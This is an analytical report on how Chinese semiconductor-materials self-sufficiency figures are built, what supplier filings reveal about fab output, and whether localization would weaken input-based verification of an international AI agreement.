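Every rate describes the same market in the same year. Real figures differ for the same reasons.

Estimates of self-sufficiency can differ because some measure value and others measure volume. Eswin's wafers sold for about half the world average price in 2025. If half the wafers used in China were Chinese and sold at that discount, the Chinese share by value would be 33 percent. NSIG had a gross margin of −17 percent that year, so its revenue also understates how many wafers it supplied.

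The choice may also explain why one source gives 10 percent for all resists when CEMIA gives 3 percent or less for KrF and ArF. Take CEMIA's highest rates, 25 percent for g-line and i-line resist and 3 percent for everything else. To reach an average of 10 percent, the older resists would have to make up at least

(10 − 3) ÷ (25 − 3) ≈ 32 percent of demand.

The 10 percent figure is plausible by volume, because the older resists are cheap. It is much less plausible by value, because ArF resists alone made up about half of the world market around 2018, according to 中国电子报. It may also include resists that are not for chips.

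Estimates of self-sufficiency can differ depending on whether they include grades that are easier to make than those used for chips. Red Avenue made over 80 times as much display resist as chip resist in 2024, so a combined figure would mostly reflect display resist. Founder notes that progress is uneven even within display resist, with Chinese makers advancing in LCD panels while foreign companies keep their monopoly in OLED. A figure for "integrated circuit" resist can also include an easier grade, because Aisen divides that category into resist for making wafers and resist for advanced packaging, which is easier to make. Combining solar and chip grades of polysilicon would have the same effect, because China makes far more of the solar grade.

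Estimates of self-sufficiency depend on whether they count demand from foreign-owned fabs in mainland China. Suppose Chinese makers supplied 1.5 million 300 mm wafers a month, all to Chinese-owned fabs. Based on the securities analyst Tang Renjie's 2025 forecast of demand in 2026, they would meet about 60 percent of those fabs' needs but only about 50 percent of the needs of all fabs in mainland China.

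Estimates of self-sufficiency depend on whether they include everything made in China or only what Chinese-owned companies make. Liu reported in 2019 that the Japanese mask maker Toppan planned to make 28 and 14 nm masks at its wholly owned plant in Shanghai. He did not count this as progress by Chinese companies, which had made no real headway in high-end chip masks in 2018. Toppan's masks would still have been domestic in a rate based on location.

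**Capacity, approval or sales.** Two of the 2018 wafer figures in the table differ largely because Khan and colleagues based their estimate of 12 percent on capacity, while Liu looked at what fabs bought and found almost nothing. NSIG's Chinese wafer maker, Zing, had passed tests at the Shanghai chipmaker Huali early in 2018 but was still selling it only small quantities. Photoresist was at a similar stage in 2024. Tom's Hardware reported notable progress on Chinese KrF and ArF resists that year but low adoption.

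Announced capacity is even less reliable. By the end of 2018, Chinese projects under construction were supposed to add 3.15 million 300 mm wafers a month. By mid-2026, the two largest makers had reached a combined capacity of about 2 million a month.

### How large is the market?

Analysts also disagree about total demand. Liao cites industry reports that put mainland China's chip materials market at $20.5 billion in 2024, or 28.4 percent of the world total. SEMI's regional table, reprinted in Evertiq's *Global semiconductor materials market reached a record $73.2B in 2025* (2026), shows China's market growing by 12.5 percent to $15.6 billion in 2025, which implies $13.9 billion for 2024.

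The two sources give similar figures for the world market, about $72 billion and $69 billion, so most of the gap comes from how much of it they attribute to China. If Chinese companies sold $3 billion of materials at home, their share of the Chinese market would be 15 percent by the first source's estimate and 22 percent by the second's.

Packaging materials accounted for 67 percent of China's spending on chip materials in 2018, by CEMIA's estimate, compared with 37 percent of global spending in 2025. A self-sufficiency rate for "semiconductor materials" in China may therefore depend more on substrates and bonding wire than on the materials fabs use.

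### Who gains from a high or a low figure

A ministry with a localization target benefits from high self-sufficiency figures when it reports results and from low ones when it asks for money. Researchers who depend on state support mostly benefit from low figures. Zhu and Huang's 2020 review of the resist industry, *国内外光刻胶产业分析及发展建议*, described China as more than three product generations behind and recommended a national research base built around the Shanghai Institute of IC Materials, where Huang was director of strategic research. In the 2019 newspaper feature, an analyst at CCID, a think tank under the industry ministry, described severe obstacles for resist makers and asked for wider insurance subsidies.

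Companies want the national rate to look low and their own products to look good. Chen Xin, who chaired the resist maker Kempur, told the same newspaper that China was not far behind in KrF technology. Liu put the localization rate at less than 1 percent for resists used on wafers of 200 mm and above. Both could be right, since a company can have a good product that few fabs buy. In the dichlorosilane case, Sunfar had to argue that its gas could replace the Japanese product but was losing sales to it.

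Brokers can use almost any self-sufficiency figure to promote stocks. Zhou Zheng of Aijian Securities told Báo Mới that low self-sufficiency in resist is a risk but also leaves great room for growth. Founder follows the low CEMIA rates it cites with a list of resist stocks to watch. Brokers could also cite a high rate as proof that the companies were winning orders.

Consultancies also have clients to please. 深企投产业研究院 advises local governments on attracting industry and helps them package projects for investors. The title of its December 2025 resist report refers to a Japanese supply cutoff crisis, though Japan has most likely not restricted ArF resist as a product.

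Foreign companies and their lobbies have differing interests in how self-sufficient China appears. Those that oppose export controls can cite high estimates as evidence that controls create competitors, while supporters of controls can cite low estimates as evidence that a cutoff would work. In the dichlorosilane case, Shin-Etsu and Air Liquide had reason to play down the Chinese gas, because the duties were harder to justify if Chinese gas could not replace theirs.

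When a publisher has an interest in the result, its figure may still be correct, but the definition behind it matters more, because the publisher can choose a convenient one without falsifying anything.

### Where the 5 percent for KrF came from

In December 2025, amid rumours of a Japanese embargo, TrendForce cited the Commercial Times as saying that China could meet only about 5 percent of its demand for KrF resist. 自由財經 repeated that figure in 2026 and put the rate for g-line and i-line resist at more than 20 percent. Neither report names a survey. Another TrendForce report gives a figure of less than 5 percent and attributes it to unnamed "industry data".

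Zhu and Huang's December 2020 review contains the same figures, about 20 percent for g-line and i-line and less than 5 percent for KrF. They took them from an October 2019 article by Jiang Hong and Wang Xiaochun in the Chinese journal 新材料产业. The figures are therefore at least seven years old, and the data behind them probably date from 2018 or earlier.

The later reports seem more likely to have copied the earlier numbers, since the numbers match and no source is given. But they could have drawn on a newer survey that happened to give the same result.

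The figure also changed from an upper limit to an estimate. "Less than 5 percent" would be true if the real rate were 1 percent, which is close to what Liu's survey suggests for 2018, but by 2025 the figure had become "about 5 percent". An analyst who took 5 percent as the rate for 2019 and CEMIA's 3 percent as the rate for 2025 would conclude that China's self-sufficiency in KrF had fallen, when it had almost certainly risen.

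### Which figures to trust

For ArF resist, CEMIA's rate of less than 1 percent is roughly right. If ArF makes up half of the 7 billion yuan resist market that Frost & Sullivan estimates for 2025, Nata's sales of just over 20 million yuan are about 0.6 percent of the ArF market, and other companies' sales could bring the total to 1 percent or slightly more. CEMIA's 3 percent for KrF is the best available figure for 2025, but it may already be too low. In nine months of that year, Red Avenue alone sold chip resist worth more than 4 percent of the whole resist market, though this includes i-line resist. A range of 3 to 10 percent seems reasonable for KrF in 2026.

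The dichlorosilane range of 24 to 31 percent is also reliable, because the ministry had figures from individual producers and a clear definition of the market. Bernstein's estimate of 50 percent for 300 mm wafers fits the makers' reported capacity and sales if it is a share of the number of wafers rather than their value, and if it includes test wafers.

The remaining ranges are much rougher:

- **g-line and i-line resist:** 20 to 25 percent. The lower end has hardly moved since 2019, so it may be out of date.
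- **Specialty gases:** about 25 to 60 percent for many products, but more for nitrogen trifluoride, which China exports, and probably close to zero for some advanced precursors.
- **Slurries and pads:** about 30 to 50 percent. Dinglong alone had roughly 31 percent of the pad market in 2024.
- **Wet chemicals:** more than 10 percent by weight, since Sinophorus alone supplied about 9 percent in 2024. There is no good evidence for an upper limit.
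- **Sputtering targets:** probably well above the 18 percent of 2018, but no recent figure has a clear enough definition to say how far.

All of these ranges combine old and new nodes. The rate for ArF resist comes closest to measuring advanced production, but it also includes dry resist for 90 nm chips.

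## What company filings reveal about fab activity

Many of the sales figures behind these estimates are public only because the suppliers are listed, or have applied to list, on a Chinese stock exchange. Their filings also contain clues about their customers, which an analyst can sometimes use to estimate how many wafers a fab starts.

### What a supplier has to publish

A company that applies to list in Shanghai files a prospectus covering several years of sales, purchases and production. The exchange responds with written questions, which the company answers publicly. The memory maker CXMT went through this process in late 2025. Its reply has 13 parts, including ones on customers, purchases and inventory, factory equipment, and dealings with related companies. The 36-page part on who controls CXMT describes a board vote in May 2023, when a director nominated by a state investor from Hefei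 opposed more borrowing by a subsidiary.

After listing, companies have to publish regular reports. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) sets the general rules, most recently in its *Administrative Measures for Information Disclosure by Listed Companies* (2025). An annual report normally gives the share of sales that went to the five largest customers, but it need not name them.

The stock exchange can ask companies to disclose more. In 2023 it told Shengong, a maker of silicon parts for etching machines, to name its five largest customers, which accounted for 66 percent of its 2022 sales. Shengong (神工股份, 2023) answered the letter but withheld the names as commercially sensitive. A year later, its reply to another letter included a warning to investors about market risks, which named YMTC as a buyer of its silicon parts.

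Companies must also publish their dealings with firms they have close ties to, such as a shared director. These notices give names and amounts, however small. NSIG's February 2025 notice lists purchases of 72,800 yuan from the chemical maker Sinophorus in 2024. It lists no sales to any of China's large fabs, because NSIG has no such tie to them.

### What NSIG disclosed and withheld

NSIG's reply to the exchange in July 2026, which explains its losses on silicon wafers, is a typical mixture of detail and omission.

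| Subject | What NSIG published | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | An index, with 2024 set at 100 | Prices in yuan |
| Use of capacity at two subsidiaries | Percentages, such as 80.54% for polished wafers at Okmetic in Finland | Output and capacity, replaced by asterisks |
| Ten largest customers of each subsidiary | Sales to each customer in 2024 and 2025 | Every name except Soitec |
| Planned products | Start of production and one letter for each customer | The rest of the name and the thickness of the layers |

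NSIG used the same customer numbers for both years, so a reader can track a customer's purchases without knowing its name. Okmetic's sales to customer #1 fell by 35 percent, from 10.0 million to 6.5 million euros, while sales to customer #2 rose by 52 percent.

Soitec, a French wafer company, probably appears by name because an NSIG executive sits on its board. This lets an analyst check the two NSIG documents against each other. The July 2026 reply lists one subsidiary's 2024 sales to Soitec as 164 million yuan, while the earlier notice gives an unaudited 176 million for the whole group. If the reply had identified Soitec only by a number, an analyst could have guessed which company it was from the similar amounts.

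The related-party notice also names a buyer that an inspector might want to look at. In 2024 NSIG sold 8.3 million yuan of products to the Shanghai IC Equipment and Materials Industry Innovation Center, which has registered capital of 11.5 billion yuan and is licensed to make chips. At about 340 yuan each, that would buy some 25,000 wafers of 300 mm, or 2,000 a month. Some of the products may be smaller wafers, and the centre may use what it buys to test machines and materials, as its name suggests. NSIG disclosed the sale only because one of its executives is a director of the centre.

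### From sales to wafer starts

With a supplier's sales to a fab, an analyst can estimate the fab's wafer starts:

wafer starts = sales ÷ price per wafer × share of prime wafers ÷ supplier's share of the fab's prime wafers

The third term removes test wafers, and the last one allows for wafers that the fab buys from other suppliers.

The sales figures in Eswin's draft prospectus suit this calculation unusually well. From 2022 the company gradually moved two customers, D1 and B1, to consignment, which means Eswin delivers wafers to the customer's store but records a sale only when the customer takes them out for use. Consigned sales therefore follow production more closely than ordinary sales, which can include wafers that customers stockpile. They made up 25.37 percent of Eswin's main revenue in 2023, or about 370 million yuan.

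Eswin's average price has to be estimated from its product sales and shipments. The Chinese news site 环球网 reports that Eswin shipped 2.35 million wafers in 2022 and 6.25 million in 2024. Dividing product sales by shipments gives about 440 yuan a wafer in 2022 and 340 in 2024, so 390 is a reasonable guess for 2023. The two customers' mix of wafers may have differed from the average, so 300 to 500 yuan is a safer range.

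Prime wafers brought in about 60 percent of Eswin's 2025 revenue. They usually cost more than test wafers, so they probably made up a slightly smaller share of the wafers sold, and the table uses 45 to 65 percent. Eswin's share of the customers' orders is the least certain estimate, because an earlier draft of its prospectus gives only its rank among suppliers to China's main memory makers, first or second. A share of 20 to 40 percent would fit that rank, but D1 and B1 may not be memory makers.

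| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consigned sales in 2023 (million yuan) | 370 | 370 | 370 |
| Price per wafer (yuan) | 500 | 390 | 300 |
| Wafers taken for use | 740,000 | 950,000 | 1,230,000 |
| Share of prime wafers | 45% | 55% | 65% |
| Prime wafers from Eswin | 333,000 | 522,000 | 802,000 |
| Eswin's share of the customers' prime wafers | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Wafer starts a month, both customers together | 69,000 | 145,000 | 334,000 |

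The high estimate is almost five times the low one. The three guesses are unlikely to all be wrong by the full amount in the same direction, and if their errors are independent, the likely range narrows to about 95,000 to 240,000. More than half of the remaining uncertainty at the upper end comes from Eswin's share of orders. The sales figure may also be too low, because D1 and B1 could still have bought some wafers in the ordinary way during the changeover.

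Without Eswin's shipment figures, an analyst might have used the world average price, which was about twice Eswin's in 2025, and produced an estimate that was too low by about half.

Eswin does not identify D1 and B1, so there is no published figure for them. The nearest comparison is with YMTC, whose two fabs produced about 200,000 wafers a month by April 2026, according to DIGITIMES. If YMTC was one of the two customers, a combined total of 145,000 in 2023 would be possible only if YMTC was much smaller then. The upper part of the range is large enough to cover YMTC at its 2026 size and another large fab. The comparison therefore rules out very little, and the estimate could not support an accusation that either customer had understated its production.

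The calculation is more useful in reverse, to estimate the localization rate from wafer starts. If the two customers' own filings showed that they started 200,000 wafers a month between them, they would have needed 2.4 million that year, and Eswin's 522,000 prime wafers would be about 22 percent of that. That would be a localization rate for two specific fabs, which is better evidence than a national average.

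Company filings may soon reveal activity at some fabs. CXMT's parent company listed in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Toyo Keizai, and YMTC has applied to list. SMIC, which was already listed, had to answer the exchange's questions in April 2026 about an acquisition it planned to pay for with shares.

### Letters, secrets and missing companies

A CSRC rule in force since July 2025 allows companies to withhold state secrets and commercial secrets. Commercial secrets include information about customers and suppliers that could seriously harm them or the company if released. In regular reports, a company can use code names, combine figures or leave out the sensitive details.

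Under the rule, a company should in principle withhold only the kinds of information it withheld when it first listed, and it needs solid evidence to withhold other kinds. If a commercial secret leaks or becomes a market rumour, the company must disclose it promptly. It must keep a record of each omission for at least ten years and send the records to the exchange and the local regulator after every regular report. The CSRC's explanatory note on the tighter rule mentions companies suspected of abusing exemptions to avoid disclosure.

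A small fab could go unnoticed in company filings even without an exemption. One that started 10,000 wafers a month would need 120,000 prime wafers a year. At 500 yuan each, they would cost 60 million yuan, less than 3 percent of Eswin's 2024 revenue, so the fab would almost certainly not be among Eswin's top five customers. The same order placed with NSIG's Shanghai subsidiary Simgui would have made the fab Simgui's second-largest customer in 2025, but it would have appeared only as a number in a table.

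Unlisted suppliers leave a larger gap, because if an unlisted resist maker sells to an unlisted fab, neither has to publish anything about the sale. Patel and colleagues describe a network of companies under Huawei's control that make materials, tools, optics and chips. They still estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024. More than half of its equipment came from American companies, which publish their own accounts.

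Changes in stocks can also mislead an analyst. If a fab cut its wafer stock from 90 days' use to 50 within a year, it would buy 11 percent fewer wafers (40 ÷ 365) without making fewer chips. NSIG reports a similar reduction among its customers. NSIG, a wafer maker, also keeps stocks. It held its inventory for about 160 days on average in 2025, and more than a sixth of its finished goods by value were over a year old. It also keeps extra raw materials in case of trade restrictions, so its purchases are an imperfect guide to its output.

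The information also arrives late. NSIG published the summary of its 2025 annual report in April 2026 and the customer tables for its two subsidiaries at the end of July, so a sale in January 2025 could take 18 months to appear. Half-year and quarterly reports are quicker but usually give less detail about customers. Replies to listing questions can also be slow. Hangzhou Semiconductor Wafer answered a September 2022 letter in June 2023.

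Foreigners can read most of these filings on open websites, though usually only in Chinese. Some companies also have to publish them in Hong Kong. SICC, a silicon carbide wafer maker that is also listed in Hong Kong, reissued its June 2026 reply there with the same commercial secrets left out. Foreign access to commercial databases is less dependable. In 2023 the Chinese data company Wind reportedly cut off some foreign clients' access to its company-registry records, which help to trace the owners of unlisted suppliers.

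### When the seller is Chinese

Localization moves sales from foreign companies' accounts to Chinese ones, for example in polysilicon. Eswin's spending with Jiangsu Xinhua, a Chinese maker of electronic-grade polysilicon, rose from 42 million yuan in 2022 to 187 million in 2024, and Xinhua's share of Eswin's purchases rose from 6 to 20 percent. The share of a polysilicon maker that Eswin calls Supplier A fell from 26 to 19 percent. NSIG bought 154 million yuan of materials from Xinhua in 2024 and expected to spend up to 400 million in 2025.

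Foreign polysilicon makers could at most have noticed that their Chinese customers were buying less than expected. Eswin's and NSIG's filings show who gained the business and roughly how much. For now, then, sales that shift to Chinese suppliers remain publicly visible if the companies involved are listed. Some Chinese filings may even disclose more than foreign suppliers' accounts, which seldom break down sales by fab.

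Chinese company filings are available only as long as Beijing allows them to be, whereas a foreign government can order its own companies to hand over invoices and Beijing cannot stop it. Beijing would not need a new law to cut off this information, because suppliers already have to withhold state secrets. If it classified purchases by certain fabs, their suppliers could not mention those purchases even in an interview or an answer to an investor.

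Chinese chip companies are raising large sums on the stock market. Closing the filings completely would probably lower their share prices, because investors could not see who buys their products. A sudden change would also attract foreign analysts' attention, for example if five suppliers stopped publishing customer tables in the same year.

A government could hide one fab more easily by having the supplier record the fab's orders under the code of an existing large customer, so that the total would look like ordinary growth. Auditors make this harder. Eswin's auditor, KPMG's Chinese firm, visited important customers, asked the main ones to confirm their purchases, and compared sales with contracts, invoices and delivery notes. Such checks can catch invented sales, but they would probably miss a real sale to a customer that was buying for someone else.

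## Would a domestic materials base end input-based verification?

If Chinese companies made every material a fab needs, Beijing could block access to all records of the fab's purchases. The harm to an AI agreement would depend on how much the agreement relied on tracking materials, and most published proposals don't rely on it much.

### What the proposals would track

Baker gives materials the largest role. He would use suppliers' sales to look for secret fabs, and a declared fab's purchases to check whether it understates its output or runs unreported machines. Inspectors could also check a declared fab by putting instruments on the machines or their power supply, watching the gates, and comparing the building with its declared layout to find hidden rooms.

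Baker counts at least five layers of defence against any serious attempt to secretly use many AI chips. But he does not include monitoring sales to secret fabs among the layers that could catch at least 90 percent of attempts. He also stresses that he is showing what is possible, not recommending a policy.

Scher and Thiergart have more doubts about materials. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they rate tracking raw materials and components as moderately feasible within one to three years, but question whether raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. They consider fab inspections and intelligence gathering highly feasible within a year. They write that a covert chip supply chain "appears very difficult" to build and that whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect one. This is convincing for a supply chain built in secret from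 scratch, but less so for a secret fab in a country with a large, legal materials industry, because only the fab would have to be secret.

Two other proposals would restrict materials. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes limiting access to silicon wafers as well as EUV machines. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes export controls on "chip manufacturing inputs". Such controls have little effect on a country that makes the inputs itself, and *An International Agreement* warns that supply bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer an agreement is delayed.

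*How to Catch a GPU*, a newer paper by Koopmanschap and Barten, hardly mentions materials. It sorts the measures in eight earlier proposals into categories, none devoted to sales of materials. Six of the proposals include tracking chip production, three include fab inspections and two include export controls on fab equipment. The paper's own case for monitoring production rests on a few companies: TSMC in advanced logic and packaging, ASML in EUV machines, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron in high-bandwidth memory.

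Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, relies on the same kind of supply chain concentration and expects tracking to become substantially harder if the chain spreads out. He classes losing the ability to track new chips as difficult to reverse.

AI 2040's *Plan A* is a scenario by Larsen, Dean and colleagues in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Chip factories, chip buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. That summary does not mention materials.

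| Proposal | What it would mainly track or restrict | Role of materials |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | Chips, chipmaking machines, fab purchases | One of several checks |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chips, fabs, registered suppliers | Possible, but of doubtful value |
| *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* | New fabs, machines, chip production | Restrict access to wafers |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Chips and their use | Possibly part of its export controls on inputs |
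| *How to Catch a GPU* | Chips, fabs, packaging, memory, EUV machines | No separate role |
| Barnett | Chips, fabs, memory, EUV machines | No separate role |
| AI 2040 | Chip factories, buyers, data centres | None in the summary of its rules |

Most of these schemes would therefore still largely work if China's material imports could no longer be tracked. However, the schemes that rely on TSMC and ASML could miss some chips made in China, since SMIC has reportedly made 7 nm chips without either company's most advanced products.

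### How much one secret fab could add

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a government could not secretly make frontier AI chips today, because a fab that can make them is too large and complex to build in secret. But a government breaking an agreement could instead use a larger number of weaker chips.

Suppose a secret 7 nm fab starts 10,000 wafers a month. Each wafer holds 60 large AI processors, half of them work, and each is a third as powerful as Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. Each wafer then yields the equivalent of 10 H100s, and the fab produces

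10,000 × 12 × 10 = 1.2 million H100-equivalents a year.

The processors would also need memory and packaging, which could delay production. Still, 1.2 million is close to the amount that already worries some researchers. A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the group behind the scenario, quotes the group's estimate that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The comment puts the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A reply points out that this median does not allow for detection, and the post acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects.

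Much smaller numbers of chips would matter under the draft treaty, which bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. The draft estimates that 16 H100s need about a week for 10²² operations, so 1,600 could reach the limit in about a week. At 10 H100-equivalents per wafer, making that many would take 160 wafers, about half a day's production at the secret fab. No comparison of material records could be accurate to 160 wafers. Input monitoring could help reveal that a secret fab exists, but it could not show that the fab's output was too small to matter.

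### The case that localization ends input-based verification

The argument has three premises:

1. Inspectors detect undeclared production through foreign suppliers, whose records the inspected government does not control.
2. Localization removes those suppliers.
3. Inspectors have no other independent evidence.

If all three are true, a domestic materials base would end input-based verification and leave nothing to replace it.

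### How much foreign suppliers know

The argument depends on foreign suppliers knowing more than they do. Some do not know exactly what their customers make, as in the dichlorosilane case, and others sell through traders. No AI agreement yet requires them to report sales, so for now localization is removing a possible source of evidence rather than one already in use.

Resist makers probably know the most, because they spend years testing a product with the fab that will use it. Their engineers should have a good idea of the node and even the layer it is for, so an order for ArF immersion resist is much more informative than an order for sulfuric acid. ArF immersion resist is also one of the materials for which Chinese companies are slowest to replace foreign suppliers, so the most useful foreign records may be among the last to disappear.

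Foreign records have another weakness, unrelated to localization. China would also want to check American fabs, which buy most of their materials from American companies or companies in allied countries. Beijing would have little reason to consider a Japanese or South Korean supplier neutral. It would probably insist on inspecting suppliers directly, and the United States could then demand the same in China. A treaty that both governments trusted might therefore need inspections of domestic suppliers even if China kept importing all its resist.

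### What would still cross the border

A fab with only Chinese suppliers might still depend on foreign companies indirectly, through the resin in its resist, the filters in its chemical plants or the quartz in its mask blanks. Inspectors could learn little about any one fab from these imports, but could use them to check a Chinese supplier's accounts. A resist maker that reported steady output while doubling its resin imports would have to explain the difference.

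Tools would reveal more about a secret fab than materials would. At 35 immersion layers per wafer, the fab needs 350,000 immersion exposures a month. If a scanner exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs for 600 hours a month, it can make 120,000 exposures in that time. The fab would therefore need about three immersion scanners, plus others for its coarser layers. Each scanner is a large machine with a serial number, and its maker usually knows where it was installed. It also needs spare parts and servicing for as long as it runs.

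Monitoring new sales would miss machines already in China, so inspectors would need a list of them. Baker's scheme would provide one by requiring countries to declare their chipmaking machines as well as their chips, with regular updates. Tracking a few hundred scanners seems far more manageable than tracking every drum of resist.

This evidence could also weaken as Chinese toolmakers become more competitive. But YMTC still imports its lithography machines, so foreign companies will probably keep supplying the most informative tools for some time, even if China produces its own materials.

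### Inspecting suppliers inside China

Input-based verification does not need foreign suppliers if inspectors have access to Chinese ones. Nuclear inspectors already work this way. Governments declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors measure it on site. A similar scheme for chips could require wafer and resist makers to declare their output, stocks and deliveries. Inspectors would compare the declared deliveries with what fabs reported receiving.

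The choice of material would matter a lot. Mainland China's fabs can process about 3.21 million 300 mm wafers a month, so the secret fab's 10,000 would be 0.3 percent of the total. A 2 percent error in the declared figures would be about 64,000 wafers, more than six times what the secret fab needs.

Immersion resist would work better than silicon wafers. Suppose China's declared fabs apply 3.5 million coats a month, 1.4 million of them at 7 nm and the rest at older nodes. The secret fab's 350,000 coats would add 10 percent to that total, about 30 times its share of the wafers. The 3.5 million is invented, but resist would still have an advantage because a 7 nm wafer uses far more immersion resist than an average one. This partly answers Scher and Thiergart's doubt about raw materials. Silicon wafers are not specific to AI, but some resists are at least specific to advanced chips.

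Inspectors could still audit only the suppliers they know about, so a secret fab with a secret supplier would not appear in the accounts. This kind of gap has been serious in nuclear inspections. An early inspection system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Governments responded with stronger rules that made it politically easier to inspect suspicious sites. Baker knows of no major failure under the stronger system.

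The second limit is that China would have to admit inspectors to its suppliers and accept challenge inspections of suspicious sites. Under the draft treaty, an Executive Council approves such visits. The council starts with only the United States and China as members and takes its active decisions by consensus, so either country could block a visit to its own territory unless the detailed rules make an exception. Suppliers would also worry about trade secrets, though inspectors would need to see quantities and customers, not recipes.

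### Evidence that does not depend on materials

Inspectors can use satellites to look for new fabs whether the resist is Japanese or Chinese. A fab is a large industrial site that steadily uses power and water and produces a lot of waste. But China is openly building many fabs, so an image of one more would prove little. Inspectors would still need a visit or people inside the fab to find out what it made.

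Localization could help or hurt the search for human sources. The verification proposals by Baker and by Scher and Thiergart both rely on tips and interviews. With a domestic supply chain, more people in China would know which fabs buy advanced materials, but they would face greater legal risks for talking than a salesman in Tokyo does. Protected channels for whistleblowers would have to work inside China to make up for the loss of sources at foreign suppliers.

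The finished chips would also need data centres to run in. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. At that rate, a year's output from the secret fab would need about 1,200 megawatts, or more if the chips were less efficient. Smaller sites are harder to find, and the paper predicts that as dangerous AI systems come to need fewer chips, searching for hidden data centres will become unworkable before controls on fabs do. The search therefore offers a useful second chance to catch a secret fab, but an agreement could not rely on it indefinitely.

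Localization removes records that outsiders can obtain without China's permission, but other evidence would remain. Even if China refused inspections, foreign governments could use satellites, intelligence and whatever tools and ingredients China still imported. If China accepted inspections of its suppliers, input-based verification could continue and might even be more complete than it would be today.

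### The one-fab test

To judge when the foreign records will stop being useful, it is better to ask whether a single fab could get a complete set of domestic materials. A national localization rate cannot show the timing.

This is a strict test. Suppose a 7 nm fab needs 20 materials that are hard to make, and each has a 95 percent chance of having a good enough Chinese version. If the chances are independent, the chance of a complete set is

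0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 percent.

A fab's chances of replacing each import are unlikely to be fully independent, since a fab that works hard to replace one will probably work on others too. That raises the chance of replacing all of them, but it would still be well below 95 percent.

Volume is rarely the obstacle. Nata can make 50 tonnes of ArF resist a year, or about 50,000 litres. If a 7 nm wafer has 35 immersion layers and each coat takes 3 millilitres, the plant could supply

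50,000 ÷ (35 × 0.003) ≈ 476,000 wafers a year,

or nearly 40,000 a month. The 3 millilitres is an assumption. At 5 millilitres, the total would be 286,000 wafers, still more than twice what the secret fab needs.

Nata's actual sales, perhaps 6 to 12 tonnes in 2025, are tiny by comparison. Even that amount would nominally cover 5,000 to 10,000 wafers a month, close to what the whole secret fab would need. But those sales probably include resists for older nodes, and Nata's approved products may not cover every fine layer at 7 nm. The fab could have enough resist overall and still be unable to make chips because it lacks a suitable one for a single contact layer.

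The same comparison for other materials gives a similar result.

| Material | Needs of a 7 nm fab starting 10,000 wafers a month | Share of one Chinese maker's capacity | Evidence of quality at 7 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime wafers | 120,000 a year | About 1% (Eswin) | NSIG claims to supply advanced processes but names no node |
| ArF immersion resist | About 13 tonnes a year | About 25% (Nata) | Some products approved; not shown for every layer |
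| Dichlorosilane | 1–2 tonnes a year | Less than 0.5% (Sunfar) | Some fabs buy it; its use in advanced chips is disputed |
| Wet chemicals | About 4,900 tonnes a year | About 1% (Sinophorus) | Good for bulk acids, weaker for special etchants and cleaners |
| Polishing pads | About 7,200 a year | Just over 1% (Dinglong) | Probably good enough for most steps |
| High-grade mask blanks | About 100 for each chip design | Unknown | None published |

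Wet chemicals and pads come closest to passing, while mask blanks and immersion resist look weakest. The table leaves out slurries, advanced precursors and dozens of other products, any of which could also lack a domestic source. A fully domestic 7 nm fab is probably not possible yet, based on the public evidence, but that evidence is thin because a fab with a complete set of domestic materials would have little reason to announce it.

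### When could one fab do without imports?

There seems to be no published forecast of when China will have a complete domestic set of materials for an advanced fab. The available forecasts cover single industries or materials, and their record is mixed.

| Forecast or target | Who made it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms supply 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025 | The state | About 30% |
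| Chinese firms supply 30% of its chipmaking equipment in 2025 | The state | About 35% |
| Projects under way in 2018 add 3.15 million 300 mm wafers a month | The projects' backers | About 2 million from the two largest makers by mid-2026 |
| China makes over 70% of the wafers its chipmakers use in 2026 | The state, according to unnamed sources | About 50% in 2025, by Bernstein's estimate |
| YMTC's third fab uses only Chinese equipment | Market sources, October 2025 | More than half by April 2026, with lithography still imported |
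| Mass production of several core resist materials for advanced nodes within five years | The chairman of Xuzhou B&C | Too early to judge |

Nearly everyone who made these forecasts had a stake in them. The state uses targets to pressure buyers, project backers needed money, and the chairman of Xuzhou B&C sells the materials he expects to perfect. Capacity forecasts have tended to come true late or only in part. Quality forecasts are harder to judge because forecasters seldom specify which product has to work at which fab.

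Outside analysts have generally stressed the difficulty. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* describes the challenge of reproducing in one country a supply chain that now spans at least six. Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature, but he is writing about entirely new ways of making chips. Chinese materials makers are copying existing products, which should be quicker.

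For verification, the most important date to estimate is probably when Chinese suppliers could meet a fab's need for ArF immersion resist, which fabs cannot stockpile for long. Nata had three approved ArF resists at the end of 2024 and six a year later. At that pace, it would have enough for a 7 nm line in the first half of 2027 if the line needed 10 resists and all six were suitable. If the line needed 20 and none of the six were suitable, it would take until the second half of 2032. The wait could be shorter if other Chinese makers supplied some of the resists or if fabs adjusted their processes to suit domestic resist. It could be longer if resists for some layers were harder to develop.

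The 2029 deal imagined in *Plan A* falls in the middle of that range. An agreement signed then might come into force just as China's advanced fabs stopped placing regular orders with foreign resist makers, so negotiators could not safely assume that those orders would continue.

Old sales records would still have some use. If a fab had bought 105 millilitres of immersion resist per wafer from Japanese suppliers for years, then declared 140 after switching to a Chinese supplier, inspectors would have good reason to ask where the extra third was going. This would work only if the Japanese suppliers had kept their records and were willing, or legally required, to share them.
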